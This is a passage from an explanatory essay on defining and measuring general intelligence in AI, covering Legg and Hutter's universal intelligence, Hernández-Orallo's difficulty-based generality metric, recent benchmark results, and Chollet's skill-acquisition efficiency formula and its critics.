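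*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that generality is possible in practice because the problems people want to solve share a great deal of structure, and neural networks happen to favor that kind of structure. This explains how one type of system can do well at many human tasks, but it does not make that system general over all computable problems.

Legg and Hutter left open whether a subtler no-free-lunch theorem might limit the score of every computable agent. Leike and Hutter's later work suggests that none does. In their version of the measure, which discounts future rewards, a program can store AIXI's first moves in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. With a long enough table, its score comes as close to AIXI's as desired. The table would be impossibly large, so the result does not apply to machines that anyone could build.

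### Is the simplest explanation more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to the simplicity weighting because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that simple and complex things coexist in nature, as particles do with galaxies and cells with mammals. People also differ greatly in what they call simple, and advanced machines might differ too.

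They add that computer scientists often defend simple hypotheses for other reasons, such as being easier to compute or generalizing better to new data. Neither argument requires the truth to be simple.

The issue has practical consequences in Dominitz and Manski's own field. In the main US household survey on employment, more than 40% of the answers about income are missing. Statisticians often make the convenient assumption that people who do not answer earn about the same as similar people who do. Collecting more answers of the same kind cannot test this assumption, because the incomes of those who do not answer would still be unknown. Dominitz and Manski prefer to report the range of conclusions that the data allow.

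Parts of this objection do not apply to the formula. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly once the machine is fixed, so the charge of vagueness applies only to the choice of machine. AIXI also keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence and gives simpler ones more weight, rather than committing to the simplest. The complaint that nothing in the evidence justifies those particular weights still stands. A defender can argue that favouring simpler hypotheses is a reasonable bet for an agent that knows nothing, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the weights describe the world, and other weights could also be reasonable.

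### LeCun, Hassabis and the limits of human generality

The same dispute reached the public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialized and only feel general. His example was chess, which humans play badly because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

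LeCun had held this view for years. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him saying that "AGI does not exist" and beginning an argument with the roughly one million nerve fibers that leave each eye. If each fiber is either on or off, three fibers can carry 8 different signals, which can be sorted into two groups in 256 ways. Six fibers can carry 64 signals, which can be sorted in about 18 billion billion ways. With a million fibers, no brain could represent more than a tiny fraction of the ways to sort their signals.

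Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted, in line with the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, able in principle to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it more remarkable that humans invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. LeCun replied, according to Webull, that the disagreement was largely about words. He conceded that the brain can in theory carry out any computation, but said it is very inefficient at most of them.

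Hassabis and LeCun therefore agree on most of the facts and differ over which limits to ignore. Taken literally, Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a home computer from the 1980s could also learn anything computable with the right program and unlimited memory and time. LeCun's standard excludes every physical system, so it cannot distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Neither standard gives a forecaster anything to check, so a usable notion of generality has to lie between them. It must assume limited resources and specify a range of tasks.

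In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as infeasible, because a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This is true if the energy is spread evenly, but not if a system spends half of it on the most heavily weighted environment, a quarter on the next, and so on. Legg and Hutter's weights favour such an allocation.

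Their case for specialization rests partly on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made large gains in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. They expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse than a specialist at either job, unless it developed specialized parts. That exception matters because, from the outside, one system with many specialized parts is hard to tell from a general one.

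SAI also depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose system A learns one skill in 1 hour and another in 100, while system B takes 10 hours for each. If both skills count equally, B is faster, averaging 10 hours against A's 50.5. If the first skill gets 95% of the weight, A is faster, averaging about 6 hours. Goldfeder and colleagues limit tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but they do not define the word, and mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions. Using economic value would bring back the standard that theory-based definitions of AGI were meant to avoid.

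### Choosing human tasks openly

The remaining option is to choose tasks that matter to people and say so openly. Chollet limits his measure to the range of human experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a list of ten abilities. Hernández-Orallo makes the same choice less obviously by using a language model as the reference machine. An open choice is easier to criticize, because anyone can read a list of abilities and object that it leaves out, say, physical skill, whereas few people could find the equivalent bias in the instruction set of a universal computer.

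A test built on human abilities does not measure intelligence in general, because it gives a machine no credit for talents outside them. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that the best human chess player is weak next to a good program, and that some animals navigate by echolocation, which people cannot do at a high level. Human abilities also don't provide a single standard. When the psychologist Lewis Terman adapted Alfred Binet's French intelligence test for American children in the early twentieth century, he had to revise it because the French age norms fitted them badly.

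A list of human tasks also becomes outdated. Legg and Hutter note that memory and arithmetic problems were once considered hallmarks of human intelligence and still appear in some tests, although they are trivial for any computer. Test designers can drop such items or give them less weight, but each revision can change a machine's score even when the machine stays the same.

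## Can generality be read from how performance changes with task difficulty?

Any list of tasks requires someone to decide how much each task counts. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) sorts tasks by difficulty instead of by subject. It calls an agent fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. A household assistant that handles every simple request but nothing harder would be general but not very capable, while a savant who excels at one hard task would be capable but not general. The *g* factor does not separate generality from capability, because it describes how scores vary across a population and cannot be used to derive how general a particular person is.

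Judging generality by how even an agent's scores are across tasks can be misleading if difficulty is ignored. In the researchers' example, two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first gets at least part of every task right, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But once each task's difficulty is included, the second agent turns out to do well on easy items and badly on hard ones, whereas the first is inconsistent at every difficulty level and gets every item in one subject area wrong.

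### From a curve to two numbers

Put difficulty, *h*, on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis put ψ(*h*), the share of tasks of that difficulty that the agent solves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the result an agent characteristic curve, and they define capability, Ψ, as the area under it:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty level 5 and none above it has a capability of 5. For any other agent, capability is the level it would reach if all its successes were on the easiest tasks.

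Generality depends on how far the successes are from that packed arrangement. The researchers multiply success at each level by its difficulty to get *M*, and from *M* they calculate the spread, *S*. Generality, Γ, is 1 divided by the spread:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\, dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

When the successes are perfectly packed, 2*M* equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. Trading a success on an easy task for one on a harder task raises *M* without changing Ψ, so the spread grows. Here are four agents on a scale from 0 to 10:

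| Agent | Capability (Ψ) | *M* | Spread (*S*) | Generality (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All four agents are equally capable. A task's difficulty predicts with certainty whether the first agent will solve it, but doesn't help predict whether the third will. The fourth agent has the lowest generality possible for an agent with a capability of 5 on this scale. To compare tests with different scales, the researchers also use a normalized version of generality, which is +1 for the first agent, 0 for the third and −1 for the fourth.

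### The older curves of item response theory

Psychometricians were drawing similar curves decades earlier. Item response theory models the probability that a person answers a test item correctly, using the gap between the person's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, *b*. A common version is

$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people, and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer. With *a* = 1 and no guessing, a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and someone two units more able succeeds 88% of the time.

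The textbook curve fixes the item and varies the person's ability. Fixing the person and varying the difficulty instead gives a falling curve like the ones above. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if this curve follows a normal distribution, the spread is that distribution's standard deviation. An agent with a capability of 5 and a spread of 1 would solve about 84% of tasks at level 4, half at level 5 and 16% at level 6.

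Item response theory and the generality metric get item difficulty from different sources. Item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together from the same answers. An item counts as hard if these test-takers tend to get it wrong, and a test-taker counts as able if they get hard items right. By the researchers' rule of thumb, this takes well over 200 test-takers, and the results apply only to that population. AI systems do not form a natural population. A developer could add a hundred copies of one specialist program to the sample, which would make the items that program solves look easy. The generality metric works with a single agent and as few as five items, but it needs a separate measure of difficulty.

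### What the curves showed for people, animals and machines

The 2021 paper contains thirteen analyses. Six of them show the variety:

| Test | Who took it | What set the difficulty | Mean normalized generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt complexity | 0.41 | 0.32 |
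| Recognizing objects in distorted images | People, macaques, neural networks | Properties of the distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odors | 10 rats | Number of odors so far | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | Share of similar flowers that belong to other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems | Share of systems that did worse than a human player | 0.88 | −0.01 |

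Capability and generality diverged most clearly in the letter series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability scores, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but failed simple ones that did not. In the maze test, capability gave almost no information about generality, and about 13% of the participants did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones.

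Most rats had nearly flat performance curves on the odor test, with no sharp limit. This goes against the usual reading of the test, which researchers often score by counting correct answers in a row, as if a rat remembered perfectly up to some limit and then failed.

In object recognition, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. The researchers suspect that the correlation of 0.92 may result from the study's design, since the images covered only a small range of difficulty.

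Spearman proposed that *g* shows more strongly in less able groups, an idea known as the law of diminishing returns. Of the thirteen analyses, only the one with iris flowers shows a clear fall in generality as capability rises. This is evidence against a version of the law that uses the new metric, which measures something different from *g*.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2011 comparison of people with Q-learning, the simple learning program that had roughly matched them. Capability was again similar, but the program came out as more general than the people. This is hard to accept in the everyday sense of "general", because Q-learning could not have read a sentence or recognized a zebra. The metric could only measure how consistent each player was within that one family of games. Similarly, a good result on the letter series or the mazes does not show that someone can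 do both. Comparing different kinds of task requires a shared difficulty scale. For the video games, the researchers had to build one from the players' own scores, so the measure again depended on a population.

### Rating tasks on many scales

A single difficulty scale may also be too few to describe an agent's performance. If a test mixes verbal and spatial tasks equally at each difficulty level, an agent that solves every verbal task and no spatial task would score one half at every level. This flat curve would look like guessing, although separate verbal and spatial curves would predict the agent's results perfectly.

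*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes this approach with 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or keeping track of what other people think. The levels of demand and ability do not depend on any population. A separate program, the assessor, uses a question's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess to predict whether a given AI system will get it right. The assessor is meant to work even on questions from benchmarks it has not seen. A system's average score is a poor predictor of success on individual questions.

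A question about how many blocks touch a hidden block in a drawing might need level 1 in quantitative reasoning but level 4 in spatial reasoning. A model with an ability of 5 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in spatial reasoning would probably fail it, even if the model scores 95% on mathematics tests.

When there are thousands of questions to rate, a language model usually does the rating. *Scales++* (2025), which uses these scales to pick small, representative subsets of large benchmarks, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on every dimension. This is cheap and anyone can repeat it. But each rating is one model's estimate of how much a question requires an ability that people have named and described, and the question might be hard for another system for a reason that no rubric covers.

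### Whose difficulty?

On the iris data, the choice of difficulty measure changed which of 419 programs ranked as most capable and most general. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to other species, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. When they instead measured difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most capable was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine. The programs' answers were the same in both cases. The choice of reference machine in universal intelligence poses a similar problem.

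For AGI, the natural measure of a task's difficulty is how hard people find it. This measure works only if machines fail in roughly the same order as people do, and by 2024 there was evidence that they didn't. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* that year, described a mismatch between task difficulty and language models' errors. According to Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Reliability*, a copy of the project's code page, the mismatch persisted in later models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

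SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 text-based trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its developers once advertised that ordinary people beat every model. The human baseline is 83.7%, from only nine participants. The developers later listed Claude Fable at 81.9%, and they have now crossed out the claim that people are ahead.

The best recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study that tested 18 models on 544 questions people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model attempted every variant four times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got all 16 attempts right in 85.8% of families.

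Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The top models therefore do better than people on a single attempt, even on questions chosen because people find them easy. The raters tried each question only once, so their consistency cannot be compared with the models'.

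The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families that are hard for it, and many of those are probably visual. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, but visual mistakes account for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

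On the characteristic curve, these failures are gaps at the easy end, where a fully general agent would have none. How serious they look depends on what counts as solving a task. An imaginary system that succeeds 97% of the time at every difficulty level up to 9, and never at higher levels, has a spread of 1.5 and a generality of 0.65. If a tester demands consistent success and the same system's success rate drops to 86%, its spread rises to 3.1 and its generality falls to 0.32.

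The exam's results can't be used to plot such a curve accurately, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. This was a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on these questions must be higher than on easy questions in general. The same method applied to people would select many long-division problems, because these are trivial for a computer and some people get them wrong.

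Machines don't share a single order of difficulty that could replace the human one, either. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one solves everything the other does. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra trails Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving color and at linking abstract concepts to images. Qwen-3.8-Max in turn trails a third model, Seed-Evolving, at counting and visual reasoning. The models do share some difficulties. Before the researchers added Astra, all eight models had failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions in each of three runs, and their accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

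Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version of the C-test, which uses a language model as its reference machine, goes furthest toward measuring difficulty on a machine's own scale. One of its series, yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, is made by reversing the names of the months, keeping the first three letters and adding a number. Those five terms take 100.6 bits to encode, about as many as thirteen terms of another series, because the model assigns a low probability to strings like "hcr3". This is a reasonable account of why the series is hard for a model trained on text, but it explains much less about why a person or a robot might struggle to count the mugs.

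## What does Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency measure?

A curve of success against difficulty shows which tasks a system can solve, but not what the system was given beforehand, which Chollet considers at least as important. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the ARC-AGI tests, explains that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors (built-in knowledge) or unlimited training data. His 2019 paper therefore proposes measuring skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, accounting for priors, experience and generalization difficulty, each of which it formally defines as a quantity.

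### Tasks, systems and skill programs

A task, *T*, is a program that presents situations, scores the responses to them and returns feedback. The intelligent system, *IS*, writes a skill program that responds to the situations in its place. If a student learns a card game and then writes instructions for a friend who has never played, the game is the task, the student is the intelligent system and the instructions are the skill program. A chess engine is also a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belongs to the engineers who wrote it.

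In the training phase, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the system uses the feedback to update itself and write a better program. The curriculum, *C*, is the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one training phase. It can vary between runs because of chance and because the system's responses affect what it sees next.

The evaluation phase starts once the system has produced its final skill program, which it can no longer rewrite. The program then does the task without the system's help. Skill is the program's average total score over all the ways the evaluation could go.

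The tester chooses the scope, which is the set of tasks that count. For each task, the tester also sets a threshold, θ, the level of skill at which the task is considered solved, and a value, ω, for how much the tester cares about reaching that level.

### Generalization difficulty

Chollet writes *H* for Kolmogorov complexity. *H*(*a* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when it has *b* to work from. Generalization difficulty is a ratio of two such lengths:

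$$GD^{\theta}_{T,C} = \frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T} \mid TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}$$

*Sol* is the shortest program that reaches the threshold during evaluation. *TrainSol* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If *Sol* is 1,000 bits long and turning *TrainSol* into *Sol* takes 200 bits, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

The paper's verbal definition seems to reverse this, describing generalization difficulty as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution explains, which would be 0.8 here. The formula gives the fraction left unexplained, and it is the better version to use because it fits Chollet's commentary, where he says that a task has zero generalization difficulty if the shortest training program already works in evaluation.

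In the earlier task of labeling four-digit strings with their first digit, the difficulty is close to 1 when every training string starts with 0, because the rule "always 0" is almost no help in specifying the true rule. With a random mixture of training strings, the difficulty is very probably close to 0.

### Priors and experience

Priors are the part of the solution that the system already holds before training starts:

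$$P^{\theta}_{IS,T} = \frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}) - H(Sol^{\theta}_{T} \mid IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}$$

Here *IS* with the subscript *t* = 0 is the system at the start. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts toward its priors. Knowing French doesn't shorten a description of how to play chess well, so it adds nothing to a system's priors for chess.

Chollet measures experience step by step, as the amount by which each new piece of data shortens what remains to be specified, and then adds up the steps:

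$$E^{\theta}_{IS,T,t} = H(Sol^{\theta}_{T} \mid IS_{t}) - H(Sol^{\theta}_{T} \mid IS_{t}, data_{t})$$

$$E^{\theta}_{IS,T,C} = \frac{1}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})} \sum_{t} E^{\theta}_{IS,T,t}$$

Data that the system has already absorbed do not add to its measured experience. But a lesson it failed to absorb counts again when repeated, so a poor learner accumulates more experience. Whether a language model's pretraining belongs under priors or experience is debatable, but either way it lowers the model's score.

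### The full formula

The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

$$I^{\theta_T}_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{Avg}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur^{\theta_T}_{T}} \left[P_C \cdot \frac{GD^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}}{P^{\theta_T}_{IS,T} + E^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}}\right]\right]$$

The fraction in the formula divides the difficulty of generalizing by all the relevant information the system had, built in or learned. *Cur* is the set of curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, and *P* with the subscript *C* is the probability of each one. The sum therefore averages over training runs, counting failed ones as zero. To get the score, the formula multiplies this average by the task's value and threshold, then averages the results over all tasks in the scope. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the best skill achievable.

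As an example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 100 bits of it. One needs 100 bits of relevant experience and the other needs 900. For simplicity, the generalization difficulty is 0.5, the value and the threshold are both 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum. In a third system, included for comparison, the developer builds the knowledge in.

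| System | Priors | Experience | Priors + experience, as a share of 1,000 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Slow learner | 100 bits | 900 bits | 1.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Preloaded system | 900 bits | 100 bits | 1.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |

All three systems would score the same on a test of skill alone. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner scores five times as high as the slow one. The ratio would be nine if the measure counted only training data, but it also counts the 100 bits of priors. The preloaded system trained on as little data as the quick learner but scores no better than the slow one, so a developer gains nothing by moving knowledge from the training data into the design.

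The example favors the slow learner, because a longer curriculum usually leaves less to generalize to. If 900 bits of experience lowered the generalization difficulty to 0.2, the slow learner's score would drop to 0.2.

The formula also gives no credit for a task with zero generalization difficulty, however little data the system needed. Chollet accepts this because he doesn't think finding the simplest program consistent with the data amounts to intelligence. This differs sharply from Legg and Hutter's approach, in which the top-ranked agent, AIXI, gives more weight to simpler explanations at every step.

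### Why human tasks, and why core knowledge

Legg and Veness see it as an advantage that universal intelligence is based on mathematics rather than on imitating people. But Chollet thinks a system can only be intelligent relative to some scope of tasks, and that the scope worth measuring is the one people share. A tester interested in human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter in human life and zero to the rest. Chollet's formula still uses program length, but only to measure how much a system knew or had to learn, not to decide which tasks matter.

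The human scope also offers a way around a practical problem. Nobody can measure a system's priors in bits, but a tester can try to hold them equal by using only tasks that draw on knowledge every person has. Chollet takes the list from developmental psychology, where researchers call it core knowledge. As Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, explains, this is knowledge that people are born with or are built to acquire soon after birth. Chollet's list has four parts:

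- objects, which hold together, persist when out of sight and push one another on contact;
- agents, which pursue goals;
- number, including counting and comparing small quantities;
- basic geometry, such as inside and outside, symmetry and distance.

Much of the evidence comes from watching where infants look. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes experiments in which researchers show an infant a scene until the infant loses interest, then change something. If the infant looks longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, the infant has probably noticed that something is wrong. In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) combine findings from infants, adult non-human primates, and children and adults in diverse cultures. They conclude that human knowledge is founded on four systems, and suggest a possible fifth for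 social partners.

The list of core knowledge systems has since grown to at least six in Spelke's *Precis of What Babies Know*: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* treats core knowledge as the strongest version of one hypothesis about why surprising events hold infants' attention. The choice of systems matters for Chollet's measure because it determines what counts as a fair starting point. If a sense of social relationships is also innate, a test limited to his four systems leaves out something that every person brings to a task.

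Test designers can still apply the list fairly strictly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the newest test in the series, the test's environments contain no letters or numbers, no recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go", so players unfamiliar with these should be at no disadvantage.

### Quantities that nobody can compute

Every term in the fraction depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so Chollet's measure shares the main practical weakness of universal intelligence, which is that it cannot be computed exactly. The logician Gurevich points out that no program can even estimate *H* to within a fixed margin of error for every object.

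He also shows that generalization difficulty depends on the programming language. Suppose the numerator of the ratio is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, giving a difficulty of 0.01. In a language where every program needs an extra million bits, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the same task moves from the easiest kind of generalization to the hardest. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes a broader version of this criticism. He traces Chollet's formalism back to Legg and Hutter's and considers both highly subjective, since each rates software through an interpreter that someone has to choose.

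The weakness is milder here than in Legg and Hutter's formula. An extra 50 bits would cut an environment's weight in universal intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁵. In the earlier example of generalization difficulty, adding 50 bits to both lengths raises the ratio only from 0.20 (200/1,000) to 0.24 (250/1,050). Only very short solutions or very strange languages produce swings like Gurevich's. He agrees that one could, at least in principle, fix a single language with as little built-in information as possible.

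Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate something close to generalization difficulty in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*. They start with a huge space of possible rules for a task, keep those that fit the training data, and estimate what fraction of those rules also work on new cases. If one in 1,024 does, a learner needs 10 bits of guidance beyond the data, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Their estimates rank image-recognition benchmarks in the expected order of difficulty, from handwritten digits to small photographs to the large ImageNet collection. Learning from a few examples of simple images came out harder than classifying complex images with plenty of data, which agrees with Chollet's intuition about difficulty.

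Boopathy and colleagues aim to capture general trends rather than precise values, and their method makes simplifying assumptions about how the data are arranged. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) replaces their upper bound with a direct estimate based on sampled rules, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. Both papers mainly estimate how much guidance a task requires, which corresponds to the numerator of Chollet's fraction. Boopathy and colleagues also compare how much of that guidance different neural network designs supply, which is closer to his idea of priors.

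A deeper objection is that the shortest program may be the wrong point of comparison. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Bennett agrees with Chollet that intelligence is efficiency in generalizing from data, but argues that choosing the simplest policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Bennett instead favors the "weakest" policy, the one that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest. If that holds beyond arithmetic, a task could have a high generalization difficulty only because Chollet's formula compares the solution with the wrong training program.

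Gurevich doubts that any of this damages the main idea. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and thinks its role is to motivate and inspire. Chollet himself writes that the definition is mainly valuable for changing how we think about evaluating AI. In practice, his team has stopped using complexities. *ARC-AGI-3* instead counts the actions a person or machine needs to solve an unfamiliar environment.

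### Choices left to the tester

Human judgment sets the scope, thresholds and values, which Chollet calls a subjective frame of reference. These choices are at least explicit, unlike those built into a reference machine.

Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning, when one student may start fast and then slow down while another starts slowly and overtakes. Chollet's formula doesn't assume a constant rate, because it counts the information needed to reach a stated threshold, but which student ranks as more efficient can depend on that threshold. Suppose both students start with 100 bits of priors. Ana needs 100 bits of experience to reach 90% and 900 to reach 99%, while Ben needs 300 and 500. At a threshold of 90%, Ana has used 200 bits in total against Ben's 400. At 99%, she has used 1,000 against his 600,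 and neither threshold is more correct than the other.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to the human scope of Chollet's definition. Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. The disagreement is mostly about the word "general", and their views on measurement are close to his. They grant that any definition based on learning has a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, and that definitions based on performance often lack one.

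A test can be narrower than the definition it is based on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that this family of definitions may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The formula itself isn't limited to puzzles, since a tester could include cooking or contract law. But people can't calculate the formula, so in public debate the puzzles tend to stand in for it. The same paper observes that the definition leaves open whether an AGI must set its own goals as well as solve tasks on request. In the 2019 formalism, the task always supplies the scoring.

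### Is intelligence more than efficient learning?

Gurevich accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but he doubts that such a broad notion can be reduced to it. Critics also ask whether the definition captures creativity or emotional intelligence. Gurevich is inclined to set emotion aside, and cites the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who says that different parts of the brain produce intelligence and emotion.

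Chen's main objection is that children learn better than adults, so Chollet's definition implies that human intelligence declines with age, which contradicts ordinary usage. This implication does conflict with some ordinary usage but not with psychology, where Cattell's fluid ability also declines after adolescence while crystallized knowledge continues to build up. Chollet deliberately built his definition around fluid ability. His definition therefore rates a promising student above an experienced judge, and anyone who considers a judge's wisdom a form of intelligence has good reason to find it incomplete.

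Chollet's formula measures efficiency by the information a system uses to learn, not the time it takes, so a system that needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from three gets a low score. Chen adds that people would rank far below AI systems because these can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points quickly, which would follow if efficiency meant speed. The formula also penalizes a system for every bit of relevant data it uses, contrary to Chen's description of the definition as requiring unlimited data and computing power, though it does leave out computing time.

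When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant accepted that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant thinks that no model will match the everyday meaning of "intelligence" well, so anyone proposing one should say which important phenomenon it captures. In his own theory, he explicitly defines "educability" and offers it as an account of a particular human capacity.

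Chollet presents his definition as useful for AI research, without claiming that it is the only true one. He wants it to capture how people cope with situations that neither they nor their teachers foresaw. ARC Prize bases its standard for AGI on this idea, requiring a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. This gives the definition a human level to aim for, which universal intelligence lacks, but the comparison works only if the people and the machine start from the same knowledge.

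## How should prior knowledge, training data and computing time be counted?

A tester can usually take a person's starting point for granted. Chollet observes that nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it using an ability that would also work on other skills. A chess engine's skill doesn't imply such an ability, because programmers can write the skill in. Language models fall somewhere in between, because no programmer wrote their skills in, but they did most of their learning before being tested.

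### Pretraining, evolution and schooling

Read strictly, Chollet's formula counts pretraining as a prior, because the model already holds that information when training on the task begins. But a tester could instead measure from the start of the network's training, and pretraining would then count as experience.

Whether a lesson counts as a prior or as experience affects the total, even though the formula adds the two together. Each repetition adds to experience until the system has learned the lesson, so a lesson that takes ten repetitions counts once as a prior but ten times as experience.

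Prior knowledge and experience have to be counted for people too. An evolved brain is clearly a prior, but schooling raises the same question as pretraining, and no one knows how much to count for either. Chollet describes two old views of the mind, one as a set of special-purpose programs supplied by evolution and the other as a blank slate filled in by experience, and thinks both are probably wrong.

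In an example with invented figures, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for everyone.

| | Person | Language model | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in by evolution or design | 300 bits | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Kept from earlier learning | 300 bits | 800 bits | 350 bits |
| Times each earlier lesson came up | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Learned from the task itself | 100 bits | 50 bits | 200 bits |
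| **Score if only the task counts** | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| **Score if earlier learning is a prior** | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| **Score if earlier learning is experience** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The language model ranks first if the tester ignores everything before the test, as most benchmarks do. The small network ranks first if the tester counts earlier learning as a prior, and the person does if it is counted as experience.

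Repetition on this scale is realistic. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports training one very small network for about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each, or about 576 million examples, drawn from a small set of public puzzles and altered copies of them.

Limiting a test to core knowledge reduces how much prior knowledge has to be counted for humans. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, and that the public training puzzles are there to expose any test-taker to all of it. This works reasonably well for humans, but much less well for a model that has also read the puzzles, their solutions and years of discussion about how to solve them.

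### Computing time, money and energy

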